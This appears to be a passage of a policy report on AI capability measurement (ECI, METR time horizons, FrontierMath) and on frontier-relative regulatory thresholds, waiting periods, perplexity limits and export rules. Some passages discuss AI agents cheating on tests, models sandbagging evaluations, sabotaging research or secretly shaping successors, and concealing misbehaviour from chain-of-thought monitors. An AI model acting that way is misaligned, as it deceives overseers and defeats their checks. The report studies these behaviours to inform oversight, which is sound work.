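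| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The ECI does not include ARC-AGI-3, but if the test had a slope of 0.2, Astra's maximum-effort scores with the two setups would imply capabilities about 19 points apart. At 15 points a year, that gap equals more than a year of progress.

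OpenAI had already objected to the standard harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that turning on the same two features raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because its customers do. ARC Prize defends the standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, and now publishes both results.

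Both are right, but for different purposes. If a regulator wants to know whether a model is dangerous, the test should use the best tools an attacker could get. If she wants to know how far one model trails another, both need comparable treatment, which could mean using the same harness or putting equal effort into finding the right one for each. The worst choice is to compare one model's score using the best tools with another's using standard ones. After Astra's launch, its score of 99.9 per cent circulated widely alongside Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made this comparison. An estimator who made the same mistake would exaggerate the leader's advantage and set the relative threshold too high.

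This can also affect the ECI. Epoch AI runs its own tests consistently, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the outside results generally come from tests that used different tools for different models.

### Faulty questions

Some test questions have a wrong answer in the key or no correct answer. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished, extremely hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version followed in June and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The corrected version has 338 problems.

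Errors like these limit how high a model can score, and they tend to make the leader look closer to its rivals than it is. Epoch AI found that 43 per cent of the problems in the easier tiers of the old version were faulty. At that rate, a perfect mathematician would score only about 57 per cent. If one model can solve 95 per cent of the sound problems and another 80 per cent, their raw scores would be about 54 and 46 per cent, so a gap of 15 percentage points would shrink to 8 or 9.

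Epoch AI now corrects for this by rescaling old scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100 per cent. A raw score of 40 per cent, for example, becomes about 70 per cent. But the correction works only for errors that someone has found, and the experts who vetted FrontierMath had missed these.

### What to do about cheating

AI agents sometimes get credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

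| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard practice) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because excluding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

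More computing power wouldn't settle whether to count cheating as failure or success. Counting it as failure probably underestimates the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. The higher figure has some justification if the rule concerns hacking, because finding a flaw in a test is a relevant skill, but hardly any if the rule concerns biology. At roughly 5 ECI points per doubling, the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours is about 13 points, enough to change a model's classification in the worked example, where the margin was 10.

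The ECI now uses METR's time horizons as one of its benchmarks, so METR's decision about cheating also affects the index. This overlap also makes agreement between the two measures less reassuring than it used to be.

### Old scores that change

Epoch AI estimates all models together, so a new result for one model can change the score of another that nobody has retested. The anchors, which fix Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, can make this change larger. Suppose that, before rescaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 2.0, GPT-5 at 3.0 and a newer model at 3.5. Each raw unit is worth 20 points, so the newer model gets 160. Then GPT-5 does badly on a new benchmark, and its raw value drops to 2.9. Its score stays at 150, so each raw unit is now worth 22.2 points, and the newer model rises to 163.3 with its raw value still at 3.5.

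Epoch AI expects such shifts to be slight when new data arrive. Changes to the method or the list of benchmarks could cause larger ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described an index with nearly 40 benchmarks. The index now has 59, and Epoch AI has since replaced the original fitting method and a large part of FrontierMath. It may also revisit the anchors.

These revisions give researchers better estimates, but they create a problem for developers with legal duties, whose models could cross a threshold because Epoch AI corrected a mathematics test. A rule could reduce this problem by naming the edition of the index that counts and stating whether a later edition can change a decision a regulator has already made.

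### Whether capability is one quantity

Better data and more careful testing would reduce most of these errors. But they would not help if there were no single quantity to measure because models' abilities varied too much between fields, as Model B's did in the biology example.

Ho and colleagues accept that capability is not really one number, but defend the simplification because it predicts most results well. Their statistical model explained an average of 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. They also tested whether their capability scores could predict METR's time horizons, which were not in the original data. They used 60 per cent of the AI models in METR's data to relate capability to time horizon, then checked the relationship on the rest. It explained 85 per cent of the variation (on a logarithmic scale),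 compared with a median of 62 per cent for individual benchmarks with enough data.

This is good evidence that a general factor exists, but weaker evidence that it can separate the leading models. The 71 and 81 per cent figures describe scores that were also used in the fit. The data also cover several years of rapid progress, and almost any test will show that GPT-5 beats models from 2023. A relative threshold usually depends on much finer distinctions. The ten best models in the study were within about 0.2 units of one another on its original scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 were about one unit apart. Among models that close together, differences in specialisation can easily outweigh differences in general capability.

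Models from the same company tend to show similar differences. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that tests recognising places from images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of essentially the same data, which found that two factors explain most of the variation. One resembles the general score. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

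The problems with a single scale are easier to see when it includes people. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of humans to the data as if they were models, and average people came out above experts. Most of the average people's scores came from common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have historically been hard for AI models, while the experts had mostly taken difficult science tests. Epoch AI explains that the index reflects how hard a task is for AI models, not for humans. Removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks restored the expected order, but left only tests on which roughly the same things are hard for humans and AI models.

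In 2026, a four-axis version of the index directly tested whether one factor is enough to summarize the scores. It gives each model separate abilities for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. It predicted each score from the others much better than a single-axis version did, by about 30 times the stated uncertainty. The best models were above every human group on science but still below the experts on abstract puzzles, a difference that a single number can't show.

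But estimating more axes takes more data, and only 6 per cent of the possible scores existed. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of axes. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything, and that new models in a family tend to improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or smaller models differently. So the evidence favours several abilities over one, but four official scores would not yet be precise enough to decide who has legal duties.

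As a compromise, Epoch AI keeps the general index and also publishes separate scores for particular fields. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160. Because the field scores use the general scale, they show where a model is unusually strong but not whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

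Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to measure hacking, because the general index contained almost none that did. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general score. A rule on cyberattacks that used the general index as its baseline would leave that model out and rank the rest almost entirely on tests of other skills.

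## How thresholds that move with the frontier behave

Once an estimator has measured the frontier, a rule can tie a threshold to it in several ways. The rule can cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run, or every model that scores within a set number of points of the best. It can apply only to models that set a new record. Or it can bar companies from using a model in AI research until the model is several months old. Researchers and companies have proposed versions of all four, and the differences between them grow when progress speeds up.

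### A ratio to the largest training run

Kumar and Manning call a threshold that moves with the frontier "frontier-connected". In their example, a regulator finds the largest existing model at the start of a three-month period. Any model trained in those three months has reporting duties if its compute is within one order of magnitude of that model's (more than a tenth as much). They also forecast how many models would fall within half an order of magnitude of the largest run (about a third of its compute) and within one and a half (about a thirtieth).

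Their forecast starts with the total compute available for AI. Past data suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while another researcher's forecast gave 3.4 times. They gave the second figure three times as much weight and arrived at about 4.1 times a year. They then assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028.

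Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. In those years, each tenfold step up in model size fairly consistently accounted for roughly ten times as much of the total compute. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, accounted for about 90 per cent of the total. They also had to guess what share the single largest run would take, and let it vary between 5 and 50 per cent. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

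| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 orders of magnitude, new models that year | 6 (3–14) | 7 (2–16) | 8 (3–15) | 8 (3–17) |
| Within 1 order of magnitude, new models that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |
| Within 1.5 orders of magnitude, new models that year | 20 (12–39) | 22 (11–46) | 24 (11–50) | 23 (11–55) |
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, total to date | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
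| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, total to date | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

The table overstates how much more stable the moving thresholds are than the fixed ones, because the first three rows count only the models released in each year, while the last two count every model so far. Counting only new models, the medians for the fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP imply about 48 in 2028, still far more than the 15 within one order of magnitude of the largest run. But if the duties last for as long as a model is in use, a regulator using the moving threshold would have about 60 models from these four years to supervise by the end of 2028, and that number would also keep growing.

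The stability also follows largely from the assumptions. Suppose the largest run takes a share s of all training compute, and models within a factor of ten of it take 90 per cent. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is 0.39 times as large as the biggest. The number of such models is then roughly

0.9 / (0.39 × s)

Total compute cancels out of the formula, so the number of models covered doesn't depend on how fast compute grows. It is about 14 when s is 16 per cent, the middle of Kumar and Manning's assumed range, 46 when s is 5 per cent, and about 5 when s is 50 per cent. The number covered by a frontier-connected threshold therefore depends on how concentrated the industry is. If one company doubled the size of its largest run while other companies' runs stayed the same size, many of its competitors would fall below the threshold and no longer have duties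 under it.

### How the forecast has held up

Kumar and Manning checked their method by "predicting" the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90 per cent intervals. This is weak support, because they had used the same years to build the forecast and some of the intervals were very wide. For 2021, the median prediction was 9 models within an order of magnitude of the largest, with an interval of 5 to 34, and the actual count was 19.

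The year 2024 is a better test because its data was left out of the fit. The forecast was 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24. However, the simulation used the actual size of the largest 2024 run as an input, which made the prediction easier. By April 2025 the count was about 30, already close to the bottom of the range forecast for that December.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above the fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, similar to the 24 that Kumar and Manning expect. For models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, it projects 11 a year in 2030, with 3 and 56 in its more extreme scenarios. The two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is little evidence that the database is complete.

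A full test would need reliable counts for 2025 and 2026, which are hard to produce because developers often don't disclose training compute. Of the 70 notable base models that Epoch AI recorded for 2023, only 44 had a known figure. The count also depends on how models are defined. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because R1 is a further-trained version of V3, whereas a regulator might count them separately. Anyone who writes a frontier-connected threshold into law has to define what counts as one model and find out the size of the largest run from a company that may prefer to keep it secret.

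### A fixed distance from the best score

The same kind of rule can use capability scores instead of compute. Suppose the best released model scores 167 on the ECI and the frontier rises 15 points a year, both close to the real figures in autumn 2026. A relative rule covers every model within 8 points of the best, so its threshold is 159. A fixed rule covers every model above 160. Both rules cover a model that scores 162.

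If the frontier is at F and rises g points a year, and the margin is m, the relative threshold after t years is F + gt − m. A model with score C falls below it when

t = (C − F + m) / g = (162 − 167 + 8) / 15 = 0.2 years

or after about ten weeks, although the model is no less dangerous. Under the fixed rule it keeps its duties. Even the record-holder, which starts 8 points above the relative threshold, keeps its duties for only 8/15 of a year, or about 28 weeks.

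The drawback of the fixed rule is the number of models it covers. Suppose five developers have models that score 167, 164, 162, 155 and 148, and every six months each developer releases a new model that scores 7.5 points higher than its last.

| Rule | Models with duties today | In six months | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 160 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Within 8 points of the best at the time | 3 | 4 | 4 |
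| Within 8 points of the best at launch, with permanent duties | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Under the fixed rule, the number of covered models quadruples in a year, and all five developers have duties by the end of that year. The relative rule never covers more than four models. Making duties permanent would prevent a model from losing them because of another developer's launch. The number of covered models would then grow by three every six months in this example, which is still slower than under the fixed rule.

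Making duties permanent would not stop the relative threshold from rising above today's frontier. In a year it will be 174, 7 points above the best model in the world today, because each new record raises it. A developer could then launch a model more capable than any that now exists and have no duties. If 5 ECI points roughly correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the longest tasks that an exempt model could manage would become eight times longer every year. This is acceptable if society's defences improve at the same rate, but the rule includes no check on whether they do.

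The frontier also moves in jumps. If a new model sets the next record at 171, the relative threshold rises from 159 to 163, and the developer of the model at 162 is freed from its duties on launch day instead of ten weeks later. A regulator who has scheduled an inspection for the following month may no longer have the authority to carry it out.

A correction to the leader's score could have the same effect overnight, without a launch. That correction would not affect the fixed rule, but changes to the scale can. If the estimator re-anchors the scale and raises every score by 3 points, the relative rule covers the same models as before, but the fixed rule now also covers a model that used to score 158.

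Kumar and Manning's three-month period would help with both jumps and corrections. If the regulator fixes the threshold at the start of each quarter, developers know which threshold applies when they plan a launch. At 15 points a year, the frontier moves less than 4 points in a quarter, so the threshold would never be badly out of date unless someone made an exceptional leap.

### An age limit for models that do AI research

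A minimum age for models can be applied without scoring their capabilities. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that companies conduct AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group, which forecasts AI progress, is worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which in turn build even better ones. If this happened very quickly, people might lose control of the process before they understood it.

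The margin in this rule is a length of time, so the capability gap it allows depends on the pace of progress. At 15 points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 11 points behind the frontier. If progress doubled to 30 points a year, it would be about 22 points behind. The rule therefore becomes stricter as progress speeds up, which AI Futures Project regards as an advantage. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object, since the rule would restrict AI development only slightly if they were right.

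A margin in points does the opposite. The record-holder in the earlier example kept its duties for 28 weeks when the frontier rose 15 points a year, but would lose them after 14 weeks at 30 points a year. A relative rule based on scores would therefore release models from scrutiny twice as fast when regulators were under most pressure. Such an acceleration is a real possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

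The age limit's proposers see other benefits in it. It would delay when an AI model could sabotage research or secretly shape its successor to share its aims. The public would also probably get each model before its developer could use it for research. This would reverse the usual order and give everyone else time to react.

Dates are easier to check than abilities, but it can be unclear when a model "finished training" because developers keep refining models long after the initial training run. If each refinement restarted the nine months, a company could never use a corrected version of an old model. If refinements did not count, it could keep an old base model and steadily make it better at research. The auditors would also have to decide which uses count as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this. It would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring,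 but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

It also considers a fixed limit, which would bar any model above a certain capability level from doing AI research. If the limit were 160 on the ECI, the model at 162 could never do AI research, however old it became. The group thinks that a single country could adopt such a limit only if it were set fairly high. An age limit is easier for companies to accept because they can eventually use every model for AI research.

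### A waiting period for models that advance the frontier

Anthropic has begun to test a much shorter wait. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not use a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training it. The company may still use the model for safety and security work. Amodei also called for legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning models that build their own successors without human involvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He suggested that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

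The table converts these periods into the progress that the frontier makes while a new model waits.

| Rule | Wait | Progress at 15 points a year | Progress at 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Amodei's proposed law, shorter wait | 60 days | 2.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Amodei's proposed law, longer wait | 90 days | 3.7 points | 7.4 points |
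| AI Futures Project's age limit | 9 months | 11.3 points | 22.5 points |

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if it takes six more generations of models to reach an AI that nobody can stop, the waits would add up to only 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

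A wait also gives human researchers time to examine a new model before that model begins work on the next one, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains. Two weeks might be enough to run a standard set of tests, but it is not long for investigating anything odd they reveal. It would be sensible to make the end of the wait depend on the findings as well as the calendar. Amodei's proposal would allow this because it gives the agency power to extend the wait.

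The wait's trigger is harder to define than its length. To "advance the frontier" could mean beating Anthropic's own best model or beating every model in the industry. Suppose a competitor holds the record at 167 and Anthropic trains a model that scores 166, well above its own previous best. Only the first meaning would require a wait, although the new model could speed up research almost as much as the competitor's. If the frontier includes competitors' unreleased models, Anthropic can't know whether it has advanced the frontier.

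Amodei's proposed law refers to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody would have to set a margin. If the margin were 3 points above the record, a company at 167 could train models that score 169, 171 and 173, none of which beats the one before it by 3 points, and gain 6 points without waiting. Measuring each model against the last one that triggered a wait would prevent this. The model at 171 would then be 4 points above the starting point and would have to wait.

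The voluntary version is also hard to enforce. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides what counts as capability research and what counts as safety research, and that nobody outside the company can check which projects used the new model. Improving a model's ability to find software bugs, for instance, could plausibly count as either. Amodei has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and his proposed law would give outside evaluators access similar to employees' access.

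His legislative proposal combines the moving trigger with fixed capability thresholds. A government agency would set the thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without adequate safeguards. Using both makes sense because they address different dangers. The waiting period slows whoever is in the lead, however capable their model is, while the thresholds would continue to apply to a dangerous model after others had overtaken it.

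### Reasons to hide or time results

Under the rule that covers models within 8 points of the best, the developer of the model at 162 would escape coverage if its own score fell by 3 points or the leader's rose by 3. It could test its own model with few tools and little computing power while insisting that the estimator give the leader's model every advantage.

The leader has duties wherever the threshold is, so a point or two on its best model's score makes no difference to that, but a higher threshold can exempt any weaker models it sells. If its second model scores 160 and the threshold is 159, that model is subject to duties. When the company launches a new model that scores 169, the threshold rises to 161 and the second model becomes exempt. The leader therefore decides when the threshold moves. An analogy with bank regulation had suggested that companies would struggle to time their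 releases around a moving threshold, which may be true of companies that follow the leader.

A rule that applies only to record-breaking models can reward a company for delaying a launch. Suppose a company has an internal model at 170 when the public record is 167, and it expects a competitor to launch one at 171 next month. Launching now would set a record, so the company would have to wait before using the model for research. It could avoid that wait by launching after the competitor. Starting the wait at the end of training, as Anthropic does, removes the benefit of a late launch only if the rule also compares the model with the frontier on that date. The company would then have to report internal results promptly, and an outsider would have to be able to check them.

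Rules with a time margin are less exposed to manipulated scores but more exposed to manipulated dates. An age limit gives a company a reason to declare training finished as early as possible. The company might then describe any later training as maintenance.

Companies also have strong reasons not to hide results. High scores attract customers and investors, and a company that deliberately looked mediocre would lose sales. The temptation to hide results is therefore greatest when they have little marketing value, such as those from a test of how well an unreleased model can do AI research. AI Futures Project expects companies to try to make their models underperform on these tests, which is known as sandbagging. It thinks auditors could usually catch them in two ways. They could give the model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out a hidden ability, and they could have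 AI tools search the company's research records for signs of training to underperform. Both methods require inside access to the company.

A company may also withhold figures for reasons unrelated to AI policy. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that American securities law makes it risky for a newly listed company to publish a figure that was missing from its prospectus. An estimator that depends on voluntary disclosure will therefore sometimes lack data, and the relative threshold will be too low until the company publishes it.

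### Controlling the frontier with its own measurement

AI Futures Project proposes that the regulator control the frontier as well as measure it. Companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside customers and, for example, 25 per cent for safety research whose results they publish, which would leave 5 per cent for making models more capable. The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety work, since competitors would get the benefits for free. Auditors inside the companies would check how the compute is used.

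The government would measure the capability of the best models, including internal ones, and adjust the required shares. The group suggests using a single measure such as the ECI, preferably with some private benchmarks and perhaps with more weight on risky abilities such as AI research. If capability rose too fast, companies would have to give up more of their research compute, and if it rose more slowly than necessary, they could have some back.

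This works like a thermostat, so it depends on accurate measurement. Suppose the government wants the frontier to rise by no more than 8 points a year, or 2 points a quarter, and each measurement of the frontier is typically wrong by 2 points in either direction. The pace is the difference between two measurements, so if their errors are independent, the measured pace is typically wrong by about 2.8 points. That is larger than the 2-point quarterly limit, so a regulator who adjusted the shares every quarter would mostly be reacting to noise. Adjusting once a year would reduce the problem, since the expected rise would be 8 points, but the regulator could then respond too late to a sudden acceleration.

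A slower measured pace is also ambiguous. If it falls from 15 points a year to 7 after the government tightens the shares, the policy may have worked, or the companies may have learned to score badly. They have more reason to do so than under a rule that merely adds paperwork, because a higher score directly reduces their research compute. Comparing the scores with evidence that companies can't easily adjust, such as audited compute use or what customers do with released models, would help distinguish these explanations.

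Controlling the frontier's speed also changes the effect of other rules that use the baseline. Suppose the 8-point rule is also in force and the government slows the frontier to 5 points a year. The model at 162 then keeps its duties for about 31 weeks instead of 10, and a record-holder keeps them for 19 months instead of 6. Developers of models some way behind the leader would gain from looser controls on the leader, because a faster frontier would release their models from these duties sooner. If a regulator used the same index for both purposes, an error in the leader's score would change both the compute shares and the list of models with duties.

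Even with perfect measurements, the compute shares have a limitation. AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, although extra time is more useful later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety work. Ideally, the project would have outside assessors estimate each company's risk directly and would limit that risk, but it considers this harder to do well.

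### Limits that wait for better monitoring

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued instead in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

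Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Testers show it text that it has not seen in training and record the probability p that it gave to each token that really came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its log-perplexity is 0.77. Its perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2, so it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.2 equally likely options. Lower scores are better. The table shows the scores OpenAI published and the typical probability each implies for the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

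| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | further major abilities, of unknown kind |

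A limit of this kind is a fixed threshold. It would change when people became better at monitoring AI, not when AI became more capable, as the relative thresholds above do, so a new capability record would not loosen it. The first company to reach the limit would have to stop, and the others would catch up. If the limit corresponded to 170 on the ECI, for example, the developer now at 148 would be level with the leader in about 18 months. The threshold under the 8-point rule would stop rising at 162, and all five developers in the earlier example would have duties within a year.

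Pachocki prefers perplexity to ordinary benchmarks because it doesn't saturate as they do. Tests written for GPT-2 were useless by GPT-4, but OpenAI has been able to track perplexity throughout. Unlike training compute, perplexity also reflects better training methods as well as bigger training runs.

Perplexity's greatest weakness as a threshold is that it measures only the first stage of training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more capable without reducing their perplexity. thezvi notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two. This is a strong argument against using perplexity alone, and it explains why the proposal also mentions "other measurements".

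Scores are also hard to compare across companies, because developers split text into tokens differently and the score is an average per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total of 800 before averaging. The model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, while the one that splits it into 800 scores 1.00. Microsoft could report a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base only because it uses OpenAI's tokens and got permission to use OpenAI's test data. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested averaging over bytes, the units in which computers store text. Both models in the example would then get the same score.

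The choice of text also affects how a model scores. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. A model trained on less code would score worse than other models of the same general ability, so its developer could stay within the limit for longer. A shared test would need many kinds of text, and an outside body would have to keep it secret so that nobody could train on it.

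A series of limits is also difficult to space. No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, because text is never fully predictable, but nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger leaps in ability as models approach that minimum. If developers agreed to pause at every reduction of 0.05, each step would therefore allow a larger jump in ability than the one before. The steps would have to shrink as models improved, but nobody could calculate by how much without knowing the minimum.

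The condition for going past a limit is vaguer than the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the monitoring milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Companies would lose money while waiting at the limit, so they would have good reason to declare a new monitor adequate. Someone would have to test whether the monitor caught misbehaviour in models that were trying to conceal it, and measuring perplexity would not help with that.

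## Thresholds that loosen when others catch up

A company that stops at an agreed limit loses money while it waits, and the public gains little if a competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime. One response is to set the threshold by what others can already do, so that a restriction loosens when rivals catch up or when someone publishes an equally good open-weight model. The United States wrote such a rule into its export controls in January 2025 and dropped it four months later. OpenAI and Anthropic have put related clauses in their safety policies. From the 1990s on, the American government also repeatedly raised its limits on supercomputer exports, partly on the grounds that buyers could get similar machines elsewhere.

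### The argument from availability

The reasoning behind all these rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Restricting a model makes people safer only by keeping a dangerous ability scarce.
2. Once an equally capable model is available elsewhere, the ability is no longer scarce.
3. From then on, the restriction imposes costs and makes nobody safer.
4. The threshold should therefore rise to the level of what is available.

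The claim about scarcity is mostly right for misuse. If the worry is that an amateur will get help with a biological weapon, restricting one model does little when he can download another that helps just as much. But some dangers come from the developer's own use of a model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work, for instance by manipulating how it trains their successors. That danger remains when a competitor builds a model with the same flaw, and the competitor then faces it too. Restrictions can also produce information, since a regulator can learn from an outside test what a model can do even if several others can do the same.

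Whether an "equally capable" model is available depends on more than test scores, because models with similar scores can differ in reliability. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time might look close on a benchmark of single steps, but the first would complete the attack about 35 per cent of the time and the second about 90 per cent.

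A model that is cheaper or easier to use than an existing one can also increase expected harm, N × P × h, by raising the number of attempts N, even if the chance of success P is the same. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack using an open-weight model that needs expensive chips and a skilled engineer. Each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and each success does $5 million of damage, so the expected harm is $5 million a year. If a free chatbot with the same ability attracts another 1,000 attempts a year, it adds $50 million to the expected annual harm, even though the ability was already available.

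An open-weight model can be more dangerous than a closed model with a higher score, because anyone who has a model's weights can more easily remove the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. An attacker may therefore prefer an open-weight model that scores 60 to a closed one that scores 70 and refuses to help. This supports the availability argument, since restricting the closed model would not hinder the attacker much.

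The claim that the restriction no longer makes anyone safer also assumes that rivals would have caught up anyway. If they caught up because they could buy the leader's chips or copy its methods, relaxing the restriction may help them catch up again. Even a restriction that only delays the spread of an ability by six months gives defenders six months to prepare.

### When everyone adds only a little

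Each company can argue that its own model adds little risk because similar models already exist. Suppose five companies sell access to equally capable models, and each company's safeguards have a serious hole 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who needs only one hole would find one 10 per cent of the time with one company on the market, and 41 per cent of the time with all five (1 − 0.9⁵).

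Yet each company can truthfully claim that it adds only 6.6 percentage points, the difference in risk between five suppliers and four. The five claims add up to 33 points, so nobody accounts for the other 8 of the 41-point total. If a regulator excused every company because its own contribution was small, the public would face four times the risk that one supplier poses.

If one of the models is open-weight and has no working safeguards, however, the attacker can always use that one, and the other four add almost nothing to the risk of this attack. The availability argument is therefore much stronger when the available model is open-weight than when a competitor hosts it and can still repair its safeguards or withdraw it.

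### The AI Diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Department of Commerce, applied the argument to AI models in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a category it called 4E091. It would normally have refused a licence except for 18 allied destinations, such as Japan and Germany. Foreign customers could still use the models over the internet.

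The bureau set even the fixed number partly according to what was already available. It left out models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored their weights all over the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a control would not have worked. It also left out all open-weight models. At the time it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the benefits of letting people publish weights outweighed the risks "for now".

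The exemption for closed models went further. In its explanation of the rule, the bureau promised not to require a licence for closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. It reasoned that anyone planning an attack would "have no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models".

The legal text, in Note 2 to the category, is worded differently. The regulator must first find the most advanced published model, then work out how many operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model "as capable, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". Any closed model trained with fewer operations than that is exempt. The number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", so the threshold can rise but better methods cannot lower it.

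The table follows a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations through some invented events.

| Event | Operations needed to match the best published model | Control starts at | Does the closed model need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule takes effect | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | yes |
| A Chinese company publishes a much stronger model | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | no |
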